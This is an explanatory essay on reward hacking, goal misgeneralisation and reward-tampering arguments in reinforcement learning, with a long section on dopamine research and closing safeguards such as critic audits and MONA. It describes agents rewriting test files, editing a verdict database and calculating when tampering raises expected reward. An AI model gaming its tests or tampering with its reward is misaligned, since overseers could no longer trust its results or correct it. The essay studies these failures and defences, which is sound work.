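An accurate critic might even have made the cheating easier to learn, though neither experiment tested this. Suppose the software agent has a 0.3 chance of passing its tests at step 150 and then rewrites the test file, which raises the chance to 1. An accurate critic would assign the whole gain of 0.7 to that edit, whereas GRPO would spread the credit over all 200 steps.

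When a learned critic supplies the reward, its errors become part of what the agent is trained to do. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a critic from an ordinary PPO run on maths problems, froze it, and trained the policy further with the critic's estimate as the only reward. The policy outperformed ordinary PPO at first but then lost the gain. The critic's scores depended partly on the length of an answer, which the policy could exploit. Correcting the scores for length and reducing them to pass or fail prevented this.

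### When the reward is right but the agent learns a proxy

The best-known experiments on this failure used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, because an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a different goal. Unlike an agent that exploits a flawed reward, it scores badly on the reward it was trained with.

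They also examined the critic, using 950 images from different parts of the levels. Its estimates were much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. During training, the coin and the wall always appeared together, so a critic could predict the reward correctly from the wall alone. In the new levels, the critic gave a high value to standing at a wall with no coin, where the agent would earn almost nothing.

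The actor and critic had apparently learned different proxies, "move right" for the actor and "be at the wall" for the critic. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. If the actor had pursued what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

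PPO uses the critic only in training, so the critic could not keep the agent at the wall in these tests. The training levels also contained nothing beyond the wall, so the actor had no chance to learn to turn around. An agent that chose its actions by comparing estimates might have stayed at the wall. This result weighs against Herd's hope of reading an agent's goals from its critic, because here the critic would have been a wrong guide to what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause the wrong behaviour even if the critic had learned the true values.

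Adding variety to training by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced the failure. A critic that credits only the wall is then wrong by as much as 10 in some levels, an error that training can correct. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But there is no general rule for how much variety is enough. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

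*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent also learned the right behaviour when it trained on the usual levels and then kept learning, without reward information, on levels with the coin elsewhere. This helps only if the agent can practise in the new situation before its mistakes matter. The agents in the original experiment had no practice on the new levels.

A proxy can also be a means to the goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest brought a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. The software agent could likewise learn to write tests because they usually led to working programs, then keep writing them after the program was finished.

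People can mistake means for ends when they design the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) argues that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, if a reviewer rewards well-structured code because it usually works, the agent earns that reward even when the program is useless. If the agent had instead learned to value good structure because it led to working programs, that value would fall after enough failures, but the reviewer's reward stays the same until someone changes it.

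### The argument that an agent would seize its reward channel

The third failure has a longer history as a theoretical argument. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an idealised agent that weighs every computable explanation of its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The agent has access to a "delusion box", a device that can replace anything the agent observes, including its reward, which lies between 0 and 1 at each step.

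Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ its expected reward per step without using the box. If the box exists, using it brings a reward of 1, so using it is worth at least P. Ignoring the box is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where the second term generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

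The threshold is 0.71 when the expected reward is 0.6, and 0.91 when it is 0.9. A more successful agent must be more confident about the box before this argument applies.

The threshold is only an upper limit. Tampering can be worthwhile at a much lower chance of working if a failed attempt barely reduces the agent's chance of honest success. Suppose the software agent has a 0.6 chance of honest success, and a failed attempt to edit the verdict takes a little time and lowers that chance to 0.57. If nobody punishes the attempt, it raises expected reward as soon as its chance of working exceeds 7 percent.

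Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe in the box. They show what such an agent would do, but not how an agent trained by ordinary methods would come to hold that belief. They also consider agents that seek to reach a goal, predict their observations or gain knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to delude itself constantly, because false observations would teach it nothing about the world.

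*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) examines how an agent interprets its reward. In one example, a software agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that it receives a 1 when users are satisfied and the hypothesis that it receives a 1 when the database contains a 1. The agent could test these by editing the database while users are unhappy. Receiving a 1 would then refute the first hypothesis but not the second. No observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward sent is what counts, because the agent only observes the reward that was sent.

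The person who set up the reward never meant the edited entry to count, but the agent in this argument can learn only from its observations. Cohen and colleagues state that the argument assumes, among other things, an advanced agent that plans in an unknown environment and learns its goal from data. They concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Ring and Orseau's work suggests why tampering need not make an agent passive. When they let the environment alter the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaved like one whose only aim was to survive, because it had to keep running to keep collecting reward.

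### Turner's reply

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputes the assumption that a trained agent wants reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

Turner argues that PPO uses the reward to calculate an update that makes some actions more likely, but the policy need not observe or represent the reward. If the software agent earned its rewards by debugging carefully, training makes it more likely to debug carefully. An agent that never edits the verdict database gets no update toward editing it, however much reward an edit would bring.

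This gives less protection the more often the agent tampers by chance. If it edits the database in one run per million, 100,000 training runs have about a 10 percent chance of including an edit. If it does so in one run per thousand, they will include about a hundred edits. With an average reward of 0.6, each successful edit gets an advantage of 0.4, so training makes further edits more likely.

The results of Khalifa and colleagues fit this account. Most of their models never learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, but a few examples were often enough to change that. By rewriting the test, the 7-billion-parameter model also altered the program that computed its reward, so it was tampering in a small way as well as exploiting a flawed measure. However, the experiment does not show that the model was optimizing for reward, because it may have only acquired a habit of rewriting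 test files. One could check by computing the reward from a protected copy of the test and telling the model so. A reward optimizer would stop rewriting the file, while a model acting from habit might continue.

In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited the essay to methods such as PPO that adjust the policy without planning through a model of the world. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it. The disagreement is partly about which systems matter. Turner's argument explains well why PPO need not produce an agent that seeks reward, but it does not rule one out. A language model can learn from text how its training works, and training could strengthen reasoning about the reward if that reasoning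 led to high scores.

### Whether an untried reward can attract an agent

The commenter who brought up heroin under Herd's post raised the same question about people. His claim that the critic would respond strongly to the drug confuses the critic with the reward. The drug would produce a strong reward if he took it, but a critic learns from rewards that have already occurred or that it has learned to predict. Someone who has never taken heroin has had no prediction error from it, so their critic may assign it no value.

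Herd pointed out in reply that the critic also evaluates the outcomes people foresee. Someone who pictures withdrawal and a ruined life has a reason to refuse a drug they have never tried. Imagined outcomes can also give someone a reason to accept, so it matters how an agent evaluates something it has never done.

If the software agent does not plan, its critic's estimate for editing the verdict database is a guess based on similar states. That guess may be low, in which case the agent has no particular reason to try the edit. But if the agent could see the database during training, it always saw a recorded 1 alongside satisfied users, as the coin appeared with the wall. A critic that learned to base its estimates on the recorded 1 would give tampering a high value before the agent had tried it.

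Inexperience does little to stop an agent that plans by predicting its reward from tampering with it. The agent can read the code that processes the verdicts on its work and infer that editing the code would produce a reward of 1. If it estimates that the edit has a 0.8 chance of working and that doing the task honestly has a 0.6 chance of earning the same reward, it will choose the edit.

The result is different if the agent predicts what will happen and then applies its current critic to the predicted outcome. Tampering would leave a database containing a 1 and a program users cannot open. A critic that has learned to respond to the users' experience will give this outcome a low value, even though the agent predicts a high reward. The agent may also predict that tampering would train its critic to value further tampering, and avoid it for that reason, as people avoid a drug because they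 expect to become addicted.

This protection depends on the critic being wrong about the reward. If an edit is certain to produce a reward of 1, the true value of making it is 1, and a low estimate is an error by the usual measure. A single successful edit, or training the critic on predicted rewards, would begin to correct that error. A more accurate critic could therefore make this agent more dangerous.

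### What it means for a value function to be aligned with a reward function

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes warned in a post that an agent's value function might differ from its reward function. Abram Demski, also an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the two should differ. For example, if an agent is rewarded for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Demski considered a value function aligned with a reward function if it solves the Bellman equation for that reward function and a given model of the world. Byrnes accepted the correction and said he had meant that the value function might differ from the expected sum of rewards.

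This definition leaves open what counts as the reward function. A critic that gives a high value to editing the database is misaligned if the reward is the users' verdict, but correct if the reward is whatever number the database contains.

Demski preferred agents that can consult their reward function directly, because he thought that having them learn it was "asking for trouble", though he conceded that writing it by hand was too. Byrnes had in mind an agent that judges its plans by its current value function. The reward occasionally changes what the agent values from outside, after the agent has acted. Such an agent has no automatic reason to tamper with its reward, although it might come to value tampering for some other reason. Byrnes pointed out that some people are hedonists and others are not. Demski found this reasonable but thought it hard to see what evidence would rule out an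 agent that wants to tamper.

Demski then proposed a stricter standard than accuracy on average, which is that an aligned value function should almost never be catastrophically wrong. An agent that searches for the highest estimate can find the one disastrous action that the value function overrates, however small the average error. He also sketched a version based on the distance between value functions but did not say how to measure it.

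Byrnes thought that a critic might not need to be close to the right values if the agent does nothing whenever its best available action has an expected value below zero. The critic would then have to give every catastrophic action a negative value, but it could be quite inaccurate about everything else. The agent would also have to act often enough to be useful, and avoid changing itself or building a successor in a way that removes the rule.

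If the software agent's reward were always 0 or 1, this rule would be useless, because no correct value could be negative. The company would have to add penalties for outcomes such as lost data. The critic would then have to recognise catastrophes that had never happened in training, with no outcomes from which to learn their values.

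## What dopamine research shows about value learning in animals and people

People work toward outcomes that are months or years away, so the brain seems to avoid some of the problems that make artificial critics unreliable. The best evidence on how it learns values comes from dopamine neurons, which release dopamine into brain areas involved in motivation and choice. The activity of many of these neurons is much like the TD prediction error, but nearly all the experiments use small rewards that arrive within seconds.

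### The cue, the reward and the missing reward

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys with the equations of TD learning. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a light came on. At first, most neurons fired a short burst just after the monkey received its reward. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the reward. If the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the reward would have come.

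The prediction error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) gives the same pattern. Suppose the reward is worth 1, γ = 1, and nothing announces the light:

| Moment | Prediction error | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, before training | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Reward, after training | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| Missing reward, after training | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Dip |

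These neurons stopped firing at the reward, so they were not signalling reward itself. They were not signalling value either, because they did not keep firing from the light until the reward arrived.

The dip came more than a second after the light, with no other event to mark the time, so the brain must keep track of the delay. Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate signal for each time step after the light, each with its own weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this. TD learning with these signals also implies that the burst should move earlier during training, one step at a time. Amo and colleagues reported a gradual shift of this kind in mice in 2022.

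Other experiments show that dopamine activity can cause learning. In the blocking procedure, a second cue normally gains no value because the first already predicts the reward. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) repeated this procedure in rats but stimulated dopamine neurons at the time of the expected reward, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

The match with TD learning is looser for individual neurons. Schultz and colleagues reported that 55 to 80 percent of dopamine neurons showed the responses they described, and that new stimuli also activated the neurons for a few presentations. In rats, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* found a significant positive error in 13 of 44 reward-responsive neurons and a significant negative error in 7. It compared only the first five trials of a block with the last five, so it may have missed weaker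 responses. Negative errors are also harder to detect because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, as *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* points out.

Some neurons do the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* describes rat neurons that fired more when an expected reward did not come and less when a reward came unexpectedly. The dopamine increase after a missing reward accompanied the rats' switch to seeking the next one. The prediction error therefore describes much of the dopamine system in simple tasks, but not all of it.

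### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In the standard theory, every dopamine neuron uses the same prediction, the average reward. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested whether different neurons use different predictions. They gave mice drops of liquid in seven sizes, chosen at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If every neuron used the average, they should all switch from a dip in firing to a burst at the same drop size.

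The dopamine neurons switched from reduced to increased firing at very different reward sizes. A drop of 5 microlitres raised the firing of 13 of 40 neurons significantly above baseline and lowered that of 10 below it. The switching points estimated from one half of the data predicted those from the other half, so noise cannot explain the differences. In a second task, odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50 percent odour significantly optimistically and nine significantly pessimistically. Chance would produce about three such responses in total.

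Dabney and colleagues explain the differences by unequal learning from good and bad news. Suppose a predictor learns with step size α₊ from positive errors and α₋ from negative ones, and a reward of 1 arrives with probability p. Its estimate settles where the two kinds of update balance:

V = α₊p / (α₊p + α₋(1 − p))

With p = 0.6 and equal step sizes, V is 0.6. If positive errors count nine times as much, V is 0.93, and if negative errors count nine times as much, it is 0.14. (The parameter τ in implicit Q-learning works the same way.) The recordings support this explanation, since neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors also tended to switch at larger rewards. The recordings do not show what causes the unequal responses, but *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes that they arise from how neurons rescale rewards.

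A set of such predictors can distinguish a certain reward of 0.6 from a 60 percent chance of a reward of 1. Their predictions all settle at 0.6 in the first case and spread out in the second. The difference matters to an animal that needs at least half a unit of food to survive, because the gamble leaves it with nothing 40 percent of the time.

The spread describes how much outcomes vary, not how little the learner knows. It would not expose the errors that critics share when they learn from the same logs. The software agent would gain even less from it. The agent's final reward is either 0 or 1, so without discounting, the average already determines the whole distribution.

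### Neurons with short and long time scales

Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Masset, Tano and colleagues trained mice on four odours, each followed by water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while in others the response declined slowly as the delay grew. Across 50 neurons, the estimated discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

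The same laboratory also recorded 43 of these neurons in a second task, in which a virtual corridor moved past the mouse until the mouse received a reward. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks were moderately correlated (0.45), which suggests that the time scale is at least partly a property of the neuron itself.

In a second Nature paper from 2025, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa and colleagues found that mouse dopamine neurons differed in both time scale and sensitivity to reward size. Using less than half a second of the neurons' response to a cue, the researchers could reconstruct a rough map of how much reward to expect and when. The predicted times correlated with when the mice began to act in anticipation of the reward.

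A value estimate with a single discount factor combines the size and delay of a reward into one number. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away and an immediate reward of 0.35 have the same value. A second estimate with γ = 0.99 gives 0.90 for the delayed reward and 0.35 for the immediate one. The delay can be calculated from the ratio of the two estimates, and the size can then be calculated from the delay and either estimate.

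The ratio is also useful before learning has finished. If both estimates started at zero and are halfway to their final values, their ratio is already correct. Masset and colleagues showed in simulations that agents with several discount factors could report the time of a reward at this stage. With a single critic, a low estimate could be due to either a distant reward or too little training.

Learning values over several time scales can also limit the errors that come with a long horizon. In another simulation, an agent saw one run through a short maze, with small random rewards along the way and one large reward. A far-sighted estimate includes more of the random rewards, so a short-sighted one is more accurate when the large reward is near, but only a far-sighted estimate can detect a large reward that is far away. An agent with both can first work out roughly where the large reward is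 and then choose which estimate to trust.

The value animals place on a reward usually drops quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that, rather than by a fixed fraction per second. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) showed in a model that a mixture of time scales produces this pattern. For example, if half the predictors have discount factors (γ) of 0.5 and half have 0.99, the average value of a reward falls by 51 percent over the first five steps but only another 8 percentage points over the next fifteen.

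The recorded neurons discount future rewards steeply. Even at a discount factor of 0.77 per second, one standard deviation above the average, a reward a minute away keeps less than a millionth of its value. The brain may use longer time scales in other tasks, and Masset and colleagues leave open how it selects among its neurons. But neurons like those they recorded could not make a mouse or a person work for a reward a month away without another mechanism.

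### Learning backward from the reward

Jeong and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), propose that dopamine marks an event as important enough for an animal to learn its causes, rather than signaling a prediction error. In their account, an animal that receives a reward looks back for events that have preceded such rewards more often than chance would explain.

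The animal can turn this backward knowledge into a forecast by counting. Suppose a tone has sounded 40 times and came before 8 of 10 rewards. A reward then follows 8 out of 40 tones, or 20 percent. Counting doesn't pass the reward's value back through a chain of estimates, so no errors build up. But the animal has to remember the tone until the reward comes, however long that takes.

In one experiment, Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. A TD learner's estimate of reward in that setting should rise with experience, so the error at each drop should shrink slightly. Jeong and colleagues' model predicted that the dopamine response would grow, and it did. This result is hard to explain with a simple TD model, although the mice might also have been learning to recognise the signs that a drop had arrived.

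Qian and colleagues answered with *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They taught mice that an odour predicted a reward, then gave extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the odour fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a second odour announced them. TD models reproduced both results if they represented the time between trials in a suitable way, and Jeong and colleagues' model did not.

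The phrase "in a suitable way" gives TD theory a lot of freedom, because a theorist can often fix a failed prediction by changing the assumptions about what the animal perceives. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training neural networks with TD learning and finding that the networks developed similar representations on their own.

The laboratory behind the causal account later found that mice given rewards spaced ten times further apart learned about as much from one experience as other mice did from ten (Burke and colleagues). A TD learner with a fixed step size would not do this, but one whose step size grew with the time between rewards could, so the finding does not by itself rule out prediction errors. It does suggest that animals partly avoid the slow correction that rare outcomes cause in a critic with a small fixed step size.

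### A drug signal that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine and amphetamine prolong the effect of dopamine on the cells that receive it. If dopamine is the brain's prediction error, these drugs may interfere with the signal that is supposed to correct mistaken values. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* describes a puzzle for the standard theory, which predicts that the dopamine response to any reward, however large, should fade once the person expects it.

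Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, supposed that a drug adds a signal D that no expectation can remove. In the notation used here, his equation is

δ = max{r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D}

Under Redish's rule, the error for a drug is never smaller than D. For ordinary rewards D is 0, so the error can't be negative, and Redish needed other processes to account for unlearning.

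The floor matters more than the added signal. Suppose the drug has an ordinary reward of 1, D = 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. Without the floor, the drug's value would rise to 1.2 and stop there, as it would for any reward of 1.2. With the floor, the value reaches 1 after about 17 doses, and every later dose adds 0.02. The value is about 2.7 after 100 doses and 21 after 1,000, so the user would give up more and more for the drug even though its effect has not changed.

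A blocking experiment with a drug as the reward would test Redish's equation. If the equation is right, the error would still be at least 0.2, so the second cue would gain 0.02 at every pairing and blocking should fail.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007. Rats first learned that one cue accompanied the drug, then received the drug with that cue and a second one together. Cocaine produced blocking, as food does, since the second cue was afterwards less rewarding to these rats than to a comparison group that had not learned about the first.

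A 2010 experiment by Marks and colleagues also conflicted with the model. Rats learned to press two levers for large doses of cocaine, and the researchers then cut the dose on one lever. The rats came to prefer the other lever, so they had lowered the value of a drug that turned out worse than expected.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that cocaine produces a signal that expectation can never cancel, at least in rats with limited exposure to the drug. They are compatible with weaker versions of this idea, in which the drug distorts learning only after long use or only in some individuals. Redish and colleagues themselves later treated such a signal as one of several ways decision-making can fail in addiction.

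Steinberg and colleagues prevented blocking by stimulating dopamine neurons directly, so an artificial signal can have the effect that Redish described. Timing may explain why the results with cocaine differed. Steinberg's group stimulated the neurons when the reward was expected, whereas cocaine raises dopamine over many minutes.

### Byrnes's model of predictors and innate circuits

Most of these theories concern only the prediction of reward. Steven Byrnes, who discussed the difference between values and rewards with Demski, thinks that the brain learns hundreds of predictions in parallel and that the value function is one of them. According to his *Two subsystems*, part of an online series he revised in 2026, more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and striatum, starts with random connections and learns during life. Genes largely fix the rest, which is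 mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes calls this fixed part the Steering Subsystem because it supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning part.

Each predictor learns to forecast one signal from the innate circuits, such as the release of digestive enzymes, goosebumps or an overall judgement that things are going well. Most of the time, the innate circuits have no evidence of their own and accept the forecast. When they do have evidence, they override the forecast with a real signal, and the predictor learns from the difference between the two.

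In Byrnes's example, a person feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. During the 30 seconds on the stairs, nothing has made the person warmer, so the innate circuits rely on the forecast that things are going well, which keeps the person climbing. Once the sweater is on, the circuits detect the warmth and send a real signal. If the sweater turned out to be wet, that signal would be worse than the forecast and would lower the forecast for next time.

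This resembles TD learning, except that a standard critic predicts the sum of future rewards, while Byrnes thinks the brain predicts something closer to the next real signal. He argues that people do not remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20. If the software agent received 0.2 for a working prototype and 1 for the finished program, and success were certain, a standard critic without discounting would start at 1.2, while a critic of Byrnes's kind would start at 0.2. With a single reward at the end, both critics would predict the same value.

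The model may also explain how people plan so far ahead. At one prediction every 0.3 seconds, a holiday next month is nearly nine million steps away, far too many for a method that moves values back one step at a time. But the thought "I am going on holiday" can be active both now and on the beach. If the predictor attaches value to that thought on the beach, the value is available a month earlier without passing through the steps between. This value can be misleading, because the same thought may come to mind both when the flights are booked and when the plan is already failing.

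If a situation does not change and the innate circuits keep accepting the forecast, the prediction error is zero and a wrong value persists, as in the earlier daydream example with γ = 1. Byrnes's remedy is a time limit. If a predictor has triggered digestive enzymes for a while and no food has come, the innate circuit shuts them off, which corrects the predictor. A similar override could end a rewarding daydream, though a built-in time limit is harder to imagine for an ideal such as freedom than for a meal.

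An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher who had proposed related ideas in 2016, judges the model sympathetically but calls it "far from validated in its details". The parts have very different support:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Innate circuits in the hypothalamus help control hunger, mating and social contact | Well supported in animals |
| Many dopamine neurons signal something like a prediction error | Well supported, with the disputes described above |
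| Different dopamine neurons train different parts of the brain | Well supported in fruit flies, which have about 20 types |
| More than 90 percent of the brain starts from random connections | Byrnes's reading of the evidence |
| Hundreds of predictors, each with a matching innate circuit | Byrnes's hypothesis |
| Innate circuits switch between accepting and overriding | A simplified model, as Byrnes acknowledges |
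| The value function predicts the next real signal instead of a sum | Byrnes's tentative preference |

Songbirds provide some of the best evidence for the general idea that the brain can compute rewards from what it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Asterisk reports that its dopamine neurons respond differently depending on whether a note moves closer to the remembered song or further from it, and that this signal weakens when the bird sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on a memory and on the social situation. The experiments do not show the switch between accepting and overriding that Byrnes proposes.

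### Emotions as a value function

In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, what in machine learning corresponds to emotions. Sutskever answered that it should be "some kind of a value function thing". He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

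Sutskever did not name the case, but it closely resembles that of EVR, a patient whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the front of his brain, along with tissue in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area above the eyes. He still scored well on intelligence tests, but he lost his savings in a bad business venture and could spend hours deciding where to eat. In later tests he could list good solutions to social problems and predict their consequences. He had kept much of the knowledge that a planner needs but seemed to lack a way to rank the options, which might be what losing a critic looks like.

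A single patient cannot show whether what was lost was emotion, value or something that supports both. In 1994, Bechara and colleagues studied a group of patients with similar damage, using four decks of cards. Two decks paid $100 a card but carried penalties that led to a net loss of $250 over ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and led to a net gain of $250. Healthy people gradually moved to the second pair, while the patients kept choosing from the first. In a follow-up, healthy people began to sweat slightly before choosing from a losing deck, and the patients did not. The researchers interpreted the sweating as an emotional warning that guides choice.

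Fellows and Farah (2005) found a simpler explanation for much of this. In the original game, the bad decks start with a series of wins, so a player has to learn that they are good and then unlearn it. When the experimenters reordered the cards so that losses appeared early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. So the patients could learn values from outcomes but had trouble revising them. That is still a fault in a value system, but it provides little evidence about emotion.

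Emotion can also make decisions worse. In an experiment by Shiv and colleagues (2005), participants could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. Betting was worth $1.25 on average, so the best policy was to bet in all 20 rounds. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84 percent of rounds and won more money than healthy people, who bet in about 58 percent and tended to stop betting after a loss.

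Sutskever also called the human value function "very, very robust", with a few exceptions around addiction. He offered hunger as another possible failure, since it misleads people surrounded by plentiful food. He thinks emotions work in so many situations because they are simple. He may be right, but the patients are poor evidence that the value function is robust. They show that people decide badly without certain parts of the brain, which would also be true if the value function were fragile.

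Human values hold up well in ordinary life but less well where someone has put effort into exploiting them. People arrived at drugs, slot machines and engineered snacks by searching for things that human motivation overrates, much as the adversaries searched for KataGo's mistakes.

It is also unclear whether emotions correspond to the value function or to the reward. Hunger and pain resemble Byrnes's real signals, which correct forecasts, while dread before an exam is more like a forecast. Sutskever said more carefully that emotions modulate the human value function in a way that evolution has fixed. He added that a value function speeds up learning, but that an agent could learn the same things without one.

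### What carries over to artificial agents

The algorithms carry over most easily, since several of them came from machine learning. Dabney and colleagues note that learning a distribution of returns can at least double the performance of deep reinforcement-learning systems, partly because it improves their internal representations. Using several discount factors also helped the four-critic method on Atari games. Neither result depends on whether the brain works this way. The recordings cover only one or two cues and delays of a few seconds, so they cannot show that TD learning is accurate over 200 steps.

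Redish's equation describes a fault that software can have even if cocaine does not work that way. Suppose a bug in the training code keeps the prediction error at 0.01 or more whenever the software agent opens a certain tool. The estimated value of opening the tool would then rise a little each time, without limit, whereas a reward of 0.01 for opening it would raise the value only by a fixed amount. Engineers could recognise the bug because the estimate would keep climbing while the users' verdicts stayed the same. If the critic's output cannot exceed 1, the estimate would stop there and look like a confident prediction.

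An artificial agent also lacks the body's frequent corrections. In Byrnes's model, a real signal about warmth, pain or hunger always arrives soon to correct a predictor. The software agent is evaluated only once, at the end of its run, and perhaps never after its release. Copying the accept-or-override arrangement would do little for it unless the company also supplied real signals to override its predictions, such as results from regular user trials.

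A brain-like critic would not come with human goals. In Byrnes's account, the innate circuits that make people care about one another's approval or suffering are separate from the machinery that learns. He cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that intelligence does not require the usual social instincts. An artificial agent may need something like curiosity early in training, but he expects developers to leave out the social drives unless they understand how those drives work and choose to include them.

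## Safeguards that check or restrict the value estimator

The software agent's critic can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices, because users judge the result only at the end of a run. The simplest safeguard is to collect more of these judgments and compare them with the critic's estimates.

### Audits against outcomes

To audit the critic, engineers save the state of a run, let the agent continue from it many times with the same policy, and compare the share of successes with the critic's estimate. This Monte Carlo check can reveal accumulated errors and outdated values even when the training loss is low.

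If the true chance of success is p, the success rate over n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, so a margin of m requires

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For p = 0.5 and m = 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384 runs. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. Li and colleagues continued maths answers 128 to 256 times from each point, which gives margins of about 9 to 6 percentage points when p = 0.5.

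To check the estimate for a single state, at step 120, the software agent would need about 31,000 further steps across 384 runs, and users would have to try the 384 resulting programs. If each run and its trial take three months, doing them one after another would take 96 years. Doing them all at once would take three months, but it would require 384 copies of the project and enough users to judge them. If training continues in the meantime, the result applies to a policy that the agent no longer follows.

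An audit can use less compute by spreading its runs over many states. Engineers could pick 384 states with an estimate of 0.5 and continue each one once. If about half the runs succeed, the critic is right on average for that group. But half of those states might have a true value of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, and the critic would pass even though it is off by 0.2 in every state.

Continuing each state twice exposes this. For every state, the engineers calculate

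(estimate − first outcome) × (estimate − second outcome)

Chance affects the two outcomes independently, so these products average out to the mean squared value error, which is 0.04 in this group. With 400 states, or 800 runs, the standard error is about 0.012, which is small enough to detect errors of 0.2 but not 0.1.

Engineers need more runs to check whether the critic ranks two actions correctly when the actions are closer in value. For an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between a patch worth 0.7 and a rewrite worth 0.4, they need about 40 runs of each. If the values are near 0.5 and differ by only 0.05, they need almost 1,600 runs of each.

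Random sampling can miss rare errors. If the critic badly overrates one state in 1,000, a random sample of 384 states has a 68 percent chance of containing no such states, while an agent that searches thousands of options will probably find one. Engineers should therefore also audit the states with the highest estimates.

The audit also needs a better standard than the training reward. If the same tests determine both the reward and the audit result, a program that recognises the tests will pass the audit too. A separate standard, such as the hidden tests Zhao and colleagues used, can expose that program. That standard is useful only while developers keep its results out of training, because an agent trained on them can learn to do well in audits.

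### Training on human foresight

Training can avoid relying on distant outcomes if someone judges each step in advance. *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a defence against multi-step reward hacking, where two or more steps together earn a high return that no single step would earn alone.

The agent takes a step, such as writing a set of tests. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, then gives an approval score, which is a forecast of how much this step will help later. The overseer may not look at what the step led to. Training makes the step more or less likely according to

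immediate reward + approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the value of everything that follows a step to that step's reward. The researchers instead cut each recorded run into single steps and train on each one as if it were a complete task, so the overseer's forecast replaces a long-horizon critic.

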